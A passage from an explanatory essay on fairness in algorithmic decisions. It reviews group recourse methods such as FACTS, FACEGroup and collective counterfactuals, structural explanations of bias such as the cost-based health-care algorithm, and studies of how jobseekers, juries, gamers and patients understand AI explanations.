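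Averages can mislead in the micro view too. In one example from the paper, a company's model turns down ten employees for promotion, five from each of two racial groups. The average effort needed to get promoted is 2.0 in the first group and 2.2 in the second, but the second average is higher only because one employee would need an effort of 6. If nobody can realistically manage more than 2, 80% of the second group can still get promoted, compared with 60% of the first.

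FACTS therefore scores every group under several definitions of fairness, some of which don't require costs. "Equal choice", for instance, counts how many actions work for at least a set share of each group, such as 70%. When FACTS does use costs, it assigns the same cost to a given action for everyone in a subgroup, so a badly chosen figure affects both sides of the comparison equally. This is a sensible response to invented costs, though it assumes that an action is equally hard for both groups.

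To find subgroups, the software lists combinations of facts that are common among the affected members of both protected groups, such as "married, full-time, clerical". It takes candidate actions from people who got the favourable decision and measures how well each action works for each protected group within a subgroup. It then ranks the subgroups by the difference. This can find subgroups that nobody had thought to name. An analyst still has to choose the protected trait, and the data have to include it.

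The main experiments used the Adult data and a simple statistical model, with no human readers. Among married, full-time clerical workers, moving to a managerial job with overtime would have changed the prediction for 72% of the men, while no action reached the 70% threshold for the women. Among never-married white people in their forties, getting married would have changed the prediction for 70% of the women, while no action reached the threshold for the men. This second result is useful as a diagnosis because it shows how heavily the model relies on marriage, though nobody should offer it as advice.

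The thresholds make these findings look starker than they are. Under this definition, an action that worked for 69% of the women would not count, and FACTS would still give the subgroup an unfairness score of infinity. The subgroup of never-married people ranked as the most unfair of thousands when the threshold was 70%, but counted as fair when it was 30%.

Small samples are another problem. The subgroups in these examples each contain about 1% to 4% of the affected men or women. In a group of 60 people, an effectiveness of 70% has a margin of error of about 12 points. The search also ranks more than 10,000 subgroups, so some would look unfair by chance even if the model treated everyone alike. One of the definitions comes with a statistical test, which would require two groups of 60 to differ by about 25 points before an auditor could be confident that the difference was real.

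### Whether people could follow the advice

AReS and FACTS build their advice from common combinations of facts, so some of the changes they suggest may be impossible for a given person. FACEGroup, from Fragkathoulas, Papanikou and colleagues (2025), restricts the search to changes that people could make in small steps. It builds a network whose points are records from the data. An arrow runs from one record to another if the change is small and permitted. For example, age can rise but not fall, and race can't change. A counterfactual is valid for someone only if a chain of arrows leads to it from their own record. A flagged claimant might reach the record of someone with three months of steady income, and from there the record of someone with six months who wasn't flagged.

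The software then picks a limited number of target records for the group. The analyst can either limit how much each person has to change and have the software maximize the number of people who can reach a target, or set the share of people who must reach one and have it minimize the largest change any of them needs. In the first case, a simple procedure picks the target that the most people can reach, then repeatedly adds the one that the most remaining people can reach. This always covers at least 63% as many people as the best possible set of targets would.

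On the Adult dataset, costs for men and women were similar except in the hardest cases. When 75% of each group had a route to a favourable prediction, the largest cost was 0.28 for women and 0.30 for men. When everyone had a route, the largest cost was 0.55 for women and 1.40 for men. A comparison of averages could easily have missed this difference. The network also separated people into subgroups with no arrows between them, and the Black subgroup faced the highest costs among both women and men.

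However, the audit left out anyone who had no route. Those people are presumably the worst off, so a group with many of them could look better off than it is. The advice is also less practical than "feasible" suggests, because in every subgroup it often included getting older, which people can only wait for.

Fragkathoulas and colleagues compared FACEGroup with AReS and with GLOBE-CE, which moves everyone in a chosen direction by different amounts. Across seven datasets, they measured the share of each method's counterfactuals that at least one person could reach through the network. On Adult it was 16% for AReS, 0.2% for GLOBE-CE and 100% for FACEGroup. FACEGroup's high score was almost guaranteed, because it selects its targets from that same network. The more informative result is how often the other methods' advice broke basic rules, such as the one against getting younger. Following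 the rules sometimes made the explanation more complicated, and on census data from California FACEGroup needed 133 targets, far too many for most people to read. The main experiments did not involve any readers.

### Making the advice itself fair

An institution could also build fairness into the advice from the start. Ezzeddine, Ammar and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Recourse for All*, trained software by trial and error to write a list of up to five actions. After each attempt, the software received a score:

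*C₀ × average success rate + C₁ × number of usable actions − C₂ × difference in success between groups − C₃ × average size of change*

The Cs are weights, which the researchers set equal. The goal of this version is equal effectiveness. The goal of another is equal choice, meaning that each group has the same number of actions that work for at least 60% of its members. A hybrid of the two is meant to treat both individuals and groups fairly.

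The researchers tested these versions on Adult, on a criminal-justice dataset with 398,582 records and on 2,149 records about Alzheimer's disease. The hybrid's actions worked for 99% of one racial group and 100% of the other on Adult, and for 85% of one sex and 86% of the other on the Alzheimer's data. Its success rate was similar to that of the best of three methods that ignore group fairness, and far steadier than that of the worst, which fell to 37.5% for one group on Adult.

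A method can treat groups equally by serving all of them worse. On the Alzheimer's data, the equal-choice version worked for 61.6% of one sex and 61.1% of the other. The version in which each person picked their own best action worked for 87% and 83%, so both groups would be better off with it despite the larger gap of 4 points.

It is also unclear how people could act on some of this advice. For Alzheimer's disease, the inputs the software could change were scores on a memory test and on assessments of daily functioning. Those scores measure the disease, and a patient can't decide to score higher. In the criminal-justice data, one of the two changeable inputs was the person's age at their latest arrest, which only another arrest would alter. The study treats both sets of inputs as things that treatment or rehabilitation could influence. Patients or people with criminal records would probably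 have questioned these inputs at once, but none were asked.

Fair advice can also make an unfair system look better than it is. If the benefits agency offered steps that cleared half of the flagged people in each group, its recourse would be equal. But 10% of group A and 2.5% of group B would still be flagged, the same fourfold difference as before. Researchers call it fairwashing when explanations make an unfair model appear fair.

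Ezzeddine and colleagues try to prevent this by training a fair model first. They accept a model if the groups' rates of favourable decisions differ by less than 10 percentage points. When the rates are low, this test allows large relative differences between groups. An agency that flagged 12% of group A and 3% of group B would pass with a gap of 9 points, even though group A would be four times as likely to be flagged.

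Manipulation can also go beyond choosing a flattering measure. Ezzeddine and colleagues cite a proof that counterfactuals can hide a model's unfairness, and experiments in which tiny changes to the data made recourse take up to 20 times as much effort for marginalised groups. An auditor who checked only the original records could therefore find that recourse takes equal effort across groups, even though this would not hold for people whose data differed very slightly. Testing altered records as well would help, but this requires access to the model, which an outside group that receives only a finished summary doesn't have. Rawal and Lakkaraju warn that AReS can also mask real bias or report bias that doesn't exist, especially in small subgroups. They recommend running it several times with different settings and treating the results as a reason to investigate further.

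### Advice that takes crowding into account

The methods so far assume that one person's success does not affect another's, which is false when places are limited. The collective counterfactuals that Ehyaei and colleagues proposed in 2024 use optimal transport, a branch of mathematics that began with the problem of moving soil to build fortifications as cheaply as possible. Here, people take the place of the soil. A plan specifies how many people should move from each starting position *x* to each new position *x′*, and its transport cost is:

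*sum over all moves of (number of people moving from x to x′) × (cost of moving from x to x′)*

Suppose a screening model rejects 300 job applicants. A one-month course would qualify any of them for warehouse work, which has 100 vacancies. Delivery driving has 200 vacancies, and training takes two months for the 150 applicants who can already drive and four months for the 150 who can't.

If each person is advised individually, everyone takes the one-month warehouse course, and 200 people finish it without a job. A plan that accounts for the number of vacancies would train all 150 drivers and 50 non-drivers for deliveries, and 100 non-drivers for the warehouse. Total training time (the transport cost) doubles from 300 months to 600, but everyone who finishes gets a job.

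In practice, nobody hands the software a list of vacancies. Ehyaei, Shirali and Samadi (2025), in *Collective Counterfactual Explanations*, instead add a penalty for crowding:

*average effort + λ × distance between where people end up and where accepted people already are*

The distance is the chi-squared divergence. For each type of position, it squares the difference between the two shares and divides by the share of accepted people, then adds up the results. If a third of current employees work in the warehouse and two thirds drive, sending everyone to the warehouse gives a distance of 2, and the collective plan gives 0. The individual advice scores 1 + 2λ and the collective plan scores 2, where lower is better. The collective plan scores better when λ is above 0.5, so whoever sets λ can determine which plan is chosen.

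The penalty works only if the people already accepted are a good guide to where there is room. The researchers justify this by assuming that, over time, people spread out in proportion to the available resources. But if an employer has long refused to hire drivers from some districts, the current workforce reflects that policy as well as the number of vacancies, and the plan would continue to disadvantage drivers from those districts.

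A plan that is best overall can also treat identical people differently. Of the 150 applicants who can't drive, 100 train for one month and 50 train for four. Ehyaei and colleagues argue that, under fairly mild mathematical conditions, similar people receive similar advice. Those conditions apply to people who vary smoothly, but these applicants come in only two types, so the plan has to split one of them. Somebody would have to decide who gets the short course, perhaps by lottery. To speed up computation, the 2025 version also lets the plan leave some people out, subject to a penalty, and anyone left out would want an explanation.

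The 2024 tests used only synthetic data, with 100 points representing rejected people and 100 representing possible destinations. The 2025 tests added the Adult, COMPAS and HELOC datasets and compared the method with six earlier ones on the cost of competition, the cost of recourse and the total. The researchers report that it did better than the earlier methods, particularly on collective goals. The tests simulated competition and did not follow real applicants.

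Spreading people out does not protect them from a change in the model. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) points out that when many applicants follow advice, they change the data the institution later uses to retrain its model. The new model may reject people who did what the old one required.

Transport costs can also help explain how a model treats a whole group, without advising any of its members. A distributional counterfactual describes the smallest change to a group's data as a whole that would make its results match a target. For group A, the target might be group B's flag rate of 5%. Every flagged claimant would have avoided the flag with a steady income, so the rate would fall from 20% to 5% if 300 of the 400 flagged members had one. If each switch to a steady income counts as 1, the transport cost is 300, or 0.15 per member of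 group A. This describes the group without assuming that 300 people could find steadier work. It doesn't explain why irregular incomes are so common in group A, and the agency's data may not contain the answer.

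## When does the cause lie outside the model?

Suppose irregular incomes are common in group A because most jobs near its members' homes are on farms that hire only for the harvest. This seasonal hiring helps explain why the agency flags 20% of the group, but it appears nowhere in the agency's model. Smart and Kasirzadeh argue that understanding some outputs requires a socio-structural explanation like this one. They limit the claim to decisions with serious social consequences. For a model that distinguishes cats from dogs, they accept that highlighting the important pixels may be enough.

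### Explaining people by their circumstances

The argument draws on an older debate in philosophy about how to explain what happens to individuals. In an example from 1981, Alan Garfinkel imagines a teacher who decides in advance to give a class one A, 24 Bs and 25 Cs. Mary gets the A. Her exam is original and thoughtful, but ten other students could have written original and thoughtful exams too and still got Bs. She gets the A because her exam is the best and the teacher allows only one A.

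*What is a (Social) Structural Explanation?* (Haslanger, 2015) uses this case to show how a structure limits what can happen. Without the curve, 50 students could receive any of 3⁵⁰ combinations of grades. The curve allows only about one in 230 million of them, and in none of those do Bob and Mary both get an A. An explanation of Mary's grade that ignores the curve treats the two grades as independent.

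Most social structures are less explicit than a grading curve. The political philosopher Iris Marion Young, whom Smart and Kasirzadeh quote, describes them as combining institutional rules, routines, resources and physical things such as buildings and roads. People inherit these conditions, which change slowly and make some actions easier and others harder. For group A, they might include the farms' hiring customs, the benefit rules and the lack of a bus to the nearest town.

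Haslanger compares three explanations of why women remain economically worse off than men. The biological explanation is that women are innately less suited to high-paying jobs. The individualistic explanation is that more women than men would rather spend time with children. The structural explanation is that women occupy a position in the economy that keeps putting them at a disadvantage.

To illustrate the structural explanation, she describes Lisa and Larry, an equally talented and experienced couple with no prejudices about gender roles. They have a baby and can't afford childcare. Women in their community earn, on average, 75% of what men earn, so it makes sense for Lisa to cut back on work. Other couples make the same calculation, employers come to expect women to leave, and the pay gap persists.

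Lisa did choose to cut back, so the individualistic explanation is partly right. But it doesn't explain why Mona, who has a different background and personality, makes the same choice. Haslanger considers the structural explanation more stable because it applies to anyone in that position. It also reveals a possible injustice that is easy to miss if women's lower earnings seem to reflect personal preference.

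Smart and Kasirzadeh apply this reasoning to an invented hiring model that favours men for executive jobs. The model deducts 0.1 points for each year of a long career gap. Such gaps affect 40% of the women and last 2.5 years on average, compared with 10% of the men and an average of one year. The average deduction is therefore 0.10 for women and 0.01 for men. Feature attribution could reveal this difference, but not why women have more gaps. Smart and Kasirzadeh trace that to the expectation that women will do most of the childcare.

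### An algorithm that predicted the wrong thing

In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to select patients for extra care, such as help from dedicated nurses. They examined the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The algorithm calculated each patient's risk score from the previous year's insurance claims, including diagnoses, medications and costs, but did not use race. Patients above the 97th percentile automatically qualified for the programme. This cutoff works like Garfinkel's curve because only 3% of patients can be above it, however many are ill.

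At the cutoff, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, while White patients with the same score had 3.8. The problem was the algorithm's target, the outcome it was trained to predict. The hospital wanted to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but the developer had trained the algorithm to predict medical costs. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, care for Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less per year, so they had to be sicker to get the same score.

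The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients' care later cost $5,147 and White patients' care cost $4,995. Anyone who checked only whether the scores matched later costs would have found little wrong.

Obermeyer and colleagues then simulated a correction by replacing White patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of those who automatically qualified rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This simulation used illnesses already on record, whereas a working model has to predict them. When the researchers trained new models, Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total cost and 26.7% when it predicted active chronic conditions.

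There were practical reasons to predict costs. The programme aimed partly to save money, sicker patients generally cost more, and insurers record costs precisely, while health has no single measure. Developers in other fields face similar choices. A policing model may predict recorded crime, which depends on where the police look, and a hiring model may predict supervisors' ratings, which may be biased.

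A benefits agency that wants to predict fraud has records only of the fraud its staff found. Suppose 2% of claimants in each group commit fraud, but staff have checked a random half of group A and a random tenth of group B. If every check is accurate, the records will show fraud by 1% of group A and 0.2% of group B. A model trained on those records could learn a fivefold difference that comes entirely from how often staff checked each group.

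### What feature attribution would miss

Smart and Kasirzadeh expect that the usual methods would identify cost as an important input to the health-care algorithm. They are probably right, since last year's costs help predict next year's. But the algorithm was also built to predict cost, and feature attribution doesn't evaluate that choice of target. Suppose two patients are equally ill, but one patient's care cost $9,000 last year and the other's cost $7,200. Feature attribution could correctly trace the second patient's lower score to lower costs, and a reader might wrongly conclude that this patient was healthier.

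Dividing the gap between the groups' average scores among the inputs wouldn't reveal the problem either, because that gap could suggest that the algorithm slightly favoured Black patients. In the data from Obermeyer and colleagues, Black patients were on average at the 52nd percentile of risk and White patients at the 50th. Black patients also made up 17.7% of those who automatically qualified but only about 12% of the sample. The disadvantage appears only when the comparison accounts for illness, since Black patients had an average of 1.9 active chronic conditions and White patients 1.2.

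A fuller explanation also has to account for the $1,801 difference. All the patients had insurance, so a lack of coverage doesn't explain it. Obermeyer and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that poorer patients may live far from care, lack transport or be unable to leave work or children. Black patients also tend to trust the health system less. Some studies trace this to the Tuskegee study, in which US government researchers withheld treatment from Black men with syphilis. In a more recent trial, Black patients randomly assigned to a Black doctor accepted more of the recommended preventive care than those assigned to a White doctor.

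The hospital's spending fits this account. Black patients had lower costs for specialists and inpatient surgery, and higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. But the study didn't measure how much each barrier contributed. Smart and Kasirzadeh attribute the lower costs to historical exclusion, poor access and underinvestment in Black communities. The hospital's data can't establish that explanation, though the wider research makes it plausible.

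### Can a structural explanation be checked?

A structural explanation that nobody can test may be little more than a plausible story. One test, from Ross (2023) in *What is social structural explanation?*, is whether changing the structure would change the outcome. In an example Ross takes from Haslanger, Jason catches the first bus of the day to a factory job that starts at 6 a.m. The city cancels the route, he can't afford another way to travel, no other shift is available, and he loses the job. The cancellation is a cause because Jason would have kept his job if the bus had kept running.

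This test is stricter than Haslanger's own account, which explains what happens to a person by citing the larger whole they belong to. Ross objects that Jason also belongs to a family and a church, but neither explains why he lost his job.

Parts of the health-care explanation pass the test. Changing the target changed which patients the model selected, and the trial with Black and White doctors showed that who provides care can affect how much care patients accept. When nobody can run an experiment, Ross allows evidence from natural experiments and observational data. But Kusner and Loftus (2020) point out in *The long road to fairer algorithms* that many causal models can fit the same data, so researchers also need outside knowledge to choose between them.

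In *Beyond Sensitive Attributes, ML Fairness Should Quantify Structural Injustice via Social Determinants* (2025), Tang, London and colleagues analysed about 54,000 breast-screening records from a US health system. On average, White women in poorer areas had their first screening over three years later than White women in richer areas. The health system used the same screening guideline everywhere, so the guideline could not explain the difference. Barriers such as poor transport or access might explain it, but the researchers explicitly make no causal claim about them.

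Another of their findings is weaker evidence. The median income of African American women in California was $38,000 in the least deprived areas and $18,800 in the most deprived. This shows that people of the same race and sex can live in very different circumstances. But the deprivation index ranks areas by socio-economic disadvantage, so lower incomes would be expected in the most deprived areas.

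One of Smart and Kasirzadeh's explanations might fail Ross's test. They suggest that their hiring model disadvantages women partly because it ignores location, since family duties limit many women to jobs near home. An auditor could add location to the model, retrain it and see whether women's scores rose. If they didn't, the low scores probably had another cause, even though family duties do limit where many women can work.

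### Who chooses between rival explanations?

Some explanations that seem to compete can both be true because they answer different questions. Lisa's wish to do what was best for her family helps explain why she cut back on work, and the pay gap helps explain why she, rather than Larry, did so. The biological and structural explanations of women's lower earnings compete more directly, and choosing between them requires evidence.

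Whoever asks the question can influence the answer. If the benefits agency asks why some claimants don't find steadier work, it will probably study the claimants. A claimants' organisation might instead ask why the agency treats seasonal work as a sign of fraud, and study the agency.

Several structural explanations of the same output can be true at once, just as several counterfactuals can. Smart and Kasirzadeh don't say who should choose among the explanations. Kusner and Loftus suggest that a rotating panel of stakeholders from different fields investigate the effects of algorithmic decisions. The panel would prevent a developer from choosing all the questions, but it would still need evidence to establish a cause.

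### What should change, and who is responsible?

Smart and Kasirzadeh argue that structural explanations make new remedies possible. For the hiring model, they suggest:

- limiting the credit for continuous experience
- rewarding varied careers
- adding training examples of successful executives who took career breaks
- having a person review candidates who rank lower mainly because of gaps

An employer could adopt all of these measures, and they might well help. But they would change only the model and how the employer uses it, not who looks after children, which Smart and Kasirzadeh consider the underlying cause.

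Tang and colleagues look for causes that a government or institution could change, such as the school funding or air quality in an area rather than its postcode. Postcode accounted for 4 of the 15 points in the benefits agency's gap, so an investigator could next ask which conditions in those areas contribute to it.

They also warn that a remedy based only on group membership can create new unfairness. In their mathematical model of college admissions, reserving places for an underrepresented minority can mean that other applicants from poor areas need higher scores than minority applicants from rich areas. They assume that academic preparation depends only on where applicants live, so the model leaves out racial discrimination within schools.

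In the health-care case, the developer chose the algorithm's target and could change it without reforming American health care. A structural explanation therefore doesn't excuse the bias, though a developer might argue that the algorithm only reflects an unequal society. The developer confirmed the bias using its own data on 3.7 million patients, then worked with Obermeyer and colleagues on a version that combined predicted health with predicted costs. Among patients with the same scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients under the original version and 7,758 more under the new one, a reduction of 84%.

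This improvement also weakens the case for requiring a full structural explanation. The researchers needed to know that costs understated Black patients' needs, but not how much of the spending gap came from transport, distrust or other causes. Someone trying to close that gap would need that breakdown.

In *From Explaining to Diagnosing*, Fahimi, State and Kasirzadeh (2025) separate bias that a developer can fix, because inequality has made the data misrepresent what they are supposed to measure, from bias that requires political action, because the data accurately reflect an unjust society. They acknowledge that the distinction isn't always clear. The hospital's data, for instance, were accurate about spending but misleading about need.

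Even when predictions are accurate, an institution decides how to use them. Fahimi and colleagues describe an Austrian algorithm that estimated jobseekers' chances of finding work, which were lower for women, older people and non-EU citizens. Under the scheme, the employment service supported only people with medium chances, because it expected those with high chances to find work without help and those with low chances to fail even with it. It could have used the same estimates to give the most help to people with the lowest chances. A structural explanation that includes decisions like this does not excuse the institution.

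### Is this still interpretability?

Smart and Kasirzadeh treat an explanation as an answer to a "why" question, so what counts as a good explanation depends on the question. They are right that describing the model's calculations only partly explains why equally ill Black patients received lower scores. But explaining the rest, which involves transport and trust, isn't a form of model interpretability, because those facts would be the same if a clerk had ranked patients by cost in a spreadsheet.

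It seems more accurate to call the approach social science combined with facts about the model (here, that it predicts costs). Who does the work matters more than what it is called. Smart and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that many machine-learning practitioners lack the training, time or incentives to study social structures. Engineers working alone might identify cost as the main input and stop there.

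### What affected people know

Affected people may know things that a developer's data leave out. Insurance claims record the care patients received, but not the appointments they never made because they couldn't leave work. A factory's attendance records might show only that Jason stopped arriving on time, while Jason knows the city cancelled his bus. Kusner and Loftus argue that affected people are best placed to provide historical context. They cite the statistician Kristian Lum, who invited people affected by bail and detention decisions to speak at conferences attended by researchers who study the algorithms used in those decisions. This led to closer collaboration, including a tutorial on the consequences of detention before trial.

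But people can know what happened to them without knowing all the causes. Lisa might sincerely say that she chose to stay at home, without mentioning the pay gap. Smart and Kasirzadeh note that people are often unaware of the structural patterns that affect them. A Black patient also can't see how much the hospital would have spent on an equally ill White patient. And the people who come forward may not be typical.

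Testimony can still suggest which explanations to test. Suppose patients say they miss appointments because the city cancelled their bus. Researchers find that missed appointments rose from 10% to 18% in the patients' district, but only from 10% to 11% in a similar district that kept its bus. If the two districts would otherwise have changed by the same amount, the cancellation explains 7 of the 8 percentage points. That assumption would be doubtful if a local clinic had closed in the same month, which patients might know before the researchers did.

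## What do affected people want to know, and does studying it together help?

People affected by an AI system have questions about it as well as knowledge to offer. For *Information That Matters*, Schmude and colleagues interviewed 24 people with little knowledge of AI. Half considered an algorithm for scoring jobseekers, known as the AMS algorithm after Austria's public employment service, and half a wristband that detects falls and monitors older people in care. Each person had 15 minutes to ask anything, then another 15 with a list of questions collected from AI developers and designers. A researcher answered aloud, and the person then voted on whether to adopt the system.

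They asked 388 questions. Almost half (187) were about technical matters, such as what the system could do, which facts it used and what mistakes it made. Another 89 concerned how people would use it, 69 its purpose and background, and 43 its data. But many of the technical questions came up only after people received the developers' list. Before that, they were more interested in what the system was for and how it would work in practice.

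The questions also depended on the system. People wanted to know whether they could shower with the wristband on. They asked why the employment service wanted the AMS algorithm, what society would gain from it, which facts it used and why, and whether jobseekers could still talk things through with a counsellor. One jobseeker asked about a right of appeal. Only four questions were about who was responsible for deploying a system, though many others were about the employment service's motives. Six of the 12 people who discussed the algorithm were counsellors, so these counts aren't limited to decision subjects.

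Other research also suggests people judge the institution along with the model. Toi Āria's *Toward Algorithmic Accountability in Public Services* describes workshops in the United States with 83 people, including child welfare staff and families involved with child welfare services. Participants' general distrust of the existing system contributed significantly to their discomfort with algorithms. Even a perfect explanation of a model might not reassure a family that distrusts the agency using it.

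An AI system's purpose is harder to explain than it sounds. An institution can easily state an official aim, but its actual reasons may come from discussions it keeps private. People may also want the institution to justify which facts the system counts, and an official aim such as "catching fraud" doesn't do that.

After getting answers, four people rated their own understanding higher and six rated it lower. Some felt that something was missing but couldn't say what. One jobseeker asked whether the researcher would have voted yes. Schmude and colleagues call this outsourcing, and warn that it can make people too dependent on whoever they ask. They suggest giving explanations to groups, whose members could draw on each other's expertise.

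### Studying the AMS algorithm alone and in groups

*Better Together?* (Schmude, Koesten and colleagues, 2024) tried this with 43 people who had no expertise in AI. Of these, 31 took part in eight focus groups and 12 took part alone. All studied the AMS algorithm, which bases its scores on facts such as age, education, nationality and work history. Counsellors could have overridden its scores if they gave a reason. The project stopped in 2021 over privacy objections, before anyone used the algorithm on real cases.

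The researchers wrote 36 explanations, each a question with a short answer on its own sheet of paper. There were nine in each of four categories:

- data, including its content and limitations
- system details, such as the facts the algorithm uses and how it weighs them
- usage, meaning how counsellors would work with it
- context, including why the employment service wanted it and who was responsible

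Everyone read a mock newspaper article, received one basic sheet from each category and could ask for the others. They then answered four questions about Harald, a fictional jobseeker: whether he could change his data, whether the algorithm would rate his chances as high, medium or low, what support he would get, and whether he could appeal. Each group also had ten minutes to decide whether the employment service should deploy the algorithm. Before and after all this, everyone privately voted on deployment and rated their understanding and their confidence in their vote.

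The individual results look like this, with the two groups of current or former jobseekers shown separately:

| | Alone (12 people) | Jobseeker groups (8) | Other groups (23) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average correct answers, out of 4 | 3.2 | 1.5 | 2.4 |
| Understanding rose / same / fell | 3 / 6 / 3 | 3 / 4 / 1 | 6 / 10 / 7 |
| Confidence rose / same / fell | 6 / 3 / 3 | 1 / 3 / 4 | 13 / 9 / 1 |
| In favour of deployment, before → after | 4 → 2 | 4 → 4 | 6 → 7 |

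People working alone did best on the questions. They often calculated Harald's exact chance of finding work, while every group only estimated it. One group of university-educated staff got stuck because the basic sheet gave only rough weights and the exact ones were on a more detailed sheet.

The comparison somewhat favors people working alone, though. They had 20 minutes for the questions, while groups had 15. Eleven of the 12 people working alone had been to university, compared with about half of those in groups. A group of job trainers and their colleagues, who already knew each other, got all four answers right by finding the relevant sheets together.

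The ratings of understanding are hard to interpret because many people who gave the same rating twice also said they now understood more. Schmude and colleagues think people judged their understanding against how much information they knew existed, which had grown. For example, someone who has read 10 of 36 sheets knows more than before, but also knows there are 26 left.

Groups developed arguments better than people working alone. In one group, a member read out a comparison of two jobseekers. Schifteh had a degree and worked in IT, and the algorithm gave her a 30% chance of finding work. Martin had only compulsory schooling and worked as a cleaner, and it gave him 52%. The others discussed why and noticed that Schifteh had lost points for the district she lived in. In another group, a member who had supported the algorithm saw that it favoured men and counted caring duties only for women.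 Three of the four people in that group switched from yes to no. People working alone often said they missed this kind of exchange.

Seven of the eight groups decided against deployment. In the private votes, support barely changed, from 14 people to 13. Seven people switched to no and six to yes, so the explanations did not simply turn people against the algorithm.

### Why did the jobseekers disengage?

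The two jobseeker groups struggled most with the explanations, although the algorithm was designed to score people like them. One member compared the sheets to letters from a court: "I understand every single word, but I don't understand the context." Another felt too stupid to answer the questions. People in these groups rarely helped each other find information, and some gave up.

Schmude and colleagues suspect that the jobseekers didn't know or trust each other enough, which would have made them more afraid of looking foolish. Being a decision subject may not have been the cause. Another group, whose members had also looked for work in the past, argued at length about whether a fact such as "four years of elementary school" can represent a person fairly. The jobseekers answered about as many questions correctly as a group of retired volunteers and a group that included employment counsellors.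 The one current jobseeker who worked alone got three of the four questions right and became more confident.

Recordings of a few conversations can show in detail how a group goes wrong. These show that an explanation that helps professionals can fail the people it matters to most. They can't show how often this happens, because only eight people took part in the jobseeker groups and all the participants came from one region. The researchers also didn't randomly assign people to work alone or together, so differences between the people may explain some of the results. The researchers say their ratings describe the range of views and don't support general conclusions.

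### What did citizens' juries want?

A citizens' jury gives people much more time. It brings together a cross-section of the public to hear witnesses, discuss a policy question and reach a conclusion. In February 2019, two 18-member juries, one in Manchester and one in Coventry, each spent five days considering whether AI systems should explain their decisions even if this makes the systems less accurate. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) reports the results.

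The jurors chose between three imaginary systems in four situations. One system was less accurate than human experts but explained its reasoning fully. Another matched the experts and could show only which facts mattered. The last beat the experts but explained nothing. The 36 jurors voted as follows:

| Decision | Full explanation, least accurate | Partial explanation | No explanation, most accurate |
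|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing a stroke | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Matching donated kidneys to patients | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Shortlisting job applicants | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Charging someone with a minor offence or offering rehabilitation | 15 | 13 | 8 |

For medical decisions, jurors cared most about saving lives and not wasting kidneys. They thought a patient mainly needs to know that there is a match. For jobs, they doubted that there is always one best candidate, and they wanted rejected applicants to learn how to improve. In criminal justice, they thought an explanation could expose bias and help the police talk to the offender about the decision. HERC, a health research centre at the University of Manchester, reports that most jurors saw no general need to explain automated decisions in situations where humans would not usually explain theirs.

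In these votes, jurors faced a trade-off that may not arise in practice. The organisers set the accuracy levels to make the options clear, and van der Veer and colleagues point out that a simple model is sometimes as accurate as a complex one. The witnesses also differed between cases. In the medical cases, jurors heard from a stroke support worker and a patient waiting for a kidney. In the other two, they heard from recruitment staff and criminal justice experts, but not from rejected applicants or people accused of offences. All the explanations concerned individual decisions, so we can't tell from the votes whether jurors would have given up some accuracy to learn how a system treats different groups.

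A jury that represents the public may also not speak for the people a system affects most. *False consensus biases AI against vulnerable stakeholders* (2024) asked Americans whether they would rather have a public servant or an AI program decide on welfare claims. The AI would be one to six weeks faster but would wrongly reject 5% to 30% more claims. Among the 506 people who answered from their own point of view, welfare claimants were more averse to the AI than non-claimants in all 36 combinations of speed and error. About 21% of the 506 were claimants, so a jury of 18 with the same mix would have about four, and the other 14 could outvote them.

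This is less of a problem when a system affects nearly everyone. *Deliberating the algorithmic future* (Pop Stefanija and Heyman, 2026) describes a jury of Brussels residents who discussed using AI to distribute electricity during brownouts. Presumably any of them could have lost power.

### How do players explain penalties to each other?

Some affected people explain AI decisions to each other without an organiser. *Mediating Community-AI Interaction through Situated Explanation* (Kou and Gui, 2020) studies players of *League of Legends*, an online team game. Its developer, Riot Games, has used AI to punish abusive behaviour since 2014. Players report each other, and the system examines the reports and chat logs and issues penalties, from a chat ban to permanent suspension. Staff rarely review these penalties. Punished players can see the chat log that counted against them, but Riot has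 not published how the system decides.

Kou and Gui analysed 112 discussions, containing 3,970 comments, on a forum that Riot ran. Many explanations drew on the community's standards. One player, suspended for 14 days, thought calling someone a "braindead monkey" was only mildly abusive, but another disagreed. Other explanations concerned how the system worked. Players debated whether it considered context, since "kill yourself" is usually abuse but can also be a warning about an item that reflects damage at the attacker. Players also advised each other on what to do next, such as contacting Riot's support team or turning off chat with opponents.

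An explanation generated by software would probably not have covered all of this. Players could post their own chat logs, ask follow-up questions and hear how others saw their behaviour. But nobody could be sure the answers were right. One player said that each level of penalty expires after about three months, and another called this "dangerously untrue". Kou and Gui couldn't check either claim. They studied how explanations arose and didn't test whether the explanations were accurate or convincing.

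In most of the exchanges that Kou and Gui quote, the players giving explanations sided with the system. That may be right when someone has used a slur. But a community's standards can be unfair to newcomers or minorities, and explaining a penalty by those standards would then repeat the unfairness. Like the benefits agency's 800 letters, the discussions concerned people the system had singled out, so they couldn't show whether the system punished some groups more often than others. The forum also depended on Riot, which closed it in March 2020.

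Kou and Gui suggest that Riot could hold open discussions or let players question the system's designers. They also recommend inviting both punished and unpunished players to help develop explanations. They did not test these ideas.

### Could a person do the explaining?

The players had to guess at much of how the system worked. A trained human explainer could know more about it and still speak the community's language. *A Global South Perspective on Explainable AI* (Effoduh, 2024) proposes explainers modelled on midwives and on griots, the West African storytellers who preserve and interpret their communities' history.

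His main example is a women's health organisation in Tanzania that used AI to interpret ultrasound scans for women who could not easily reach or afford a specialist. The software sometimes flagged a possible problem without an explanation, or gave different assessments in successive scans. This worried some women and made others doubt its accuracy. The organisation's staff, mainly midwives and public health specialists, asked the developers to train them. They learned about the software's data, performance and limits, and some then explained its results to patients in Swahili. They described possible errors, used familiar anecdotes, told women when they needed a standard follow-up and answered other questions about pregnancy.

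Effoduh reports that this improved the women's understanding and trust. His evidence comes from field observation, with no comparison group or test of what the women understood. More trust is helpful only if the software is reliable, and a friendly explainer could make people trust a poor system. The midwives knew enough about pregnancy to question a result, which gave them some protection against this.

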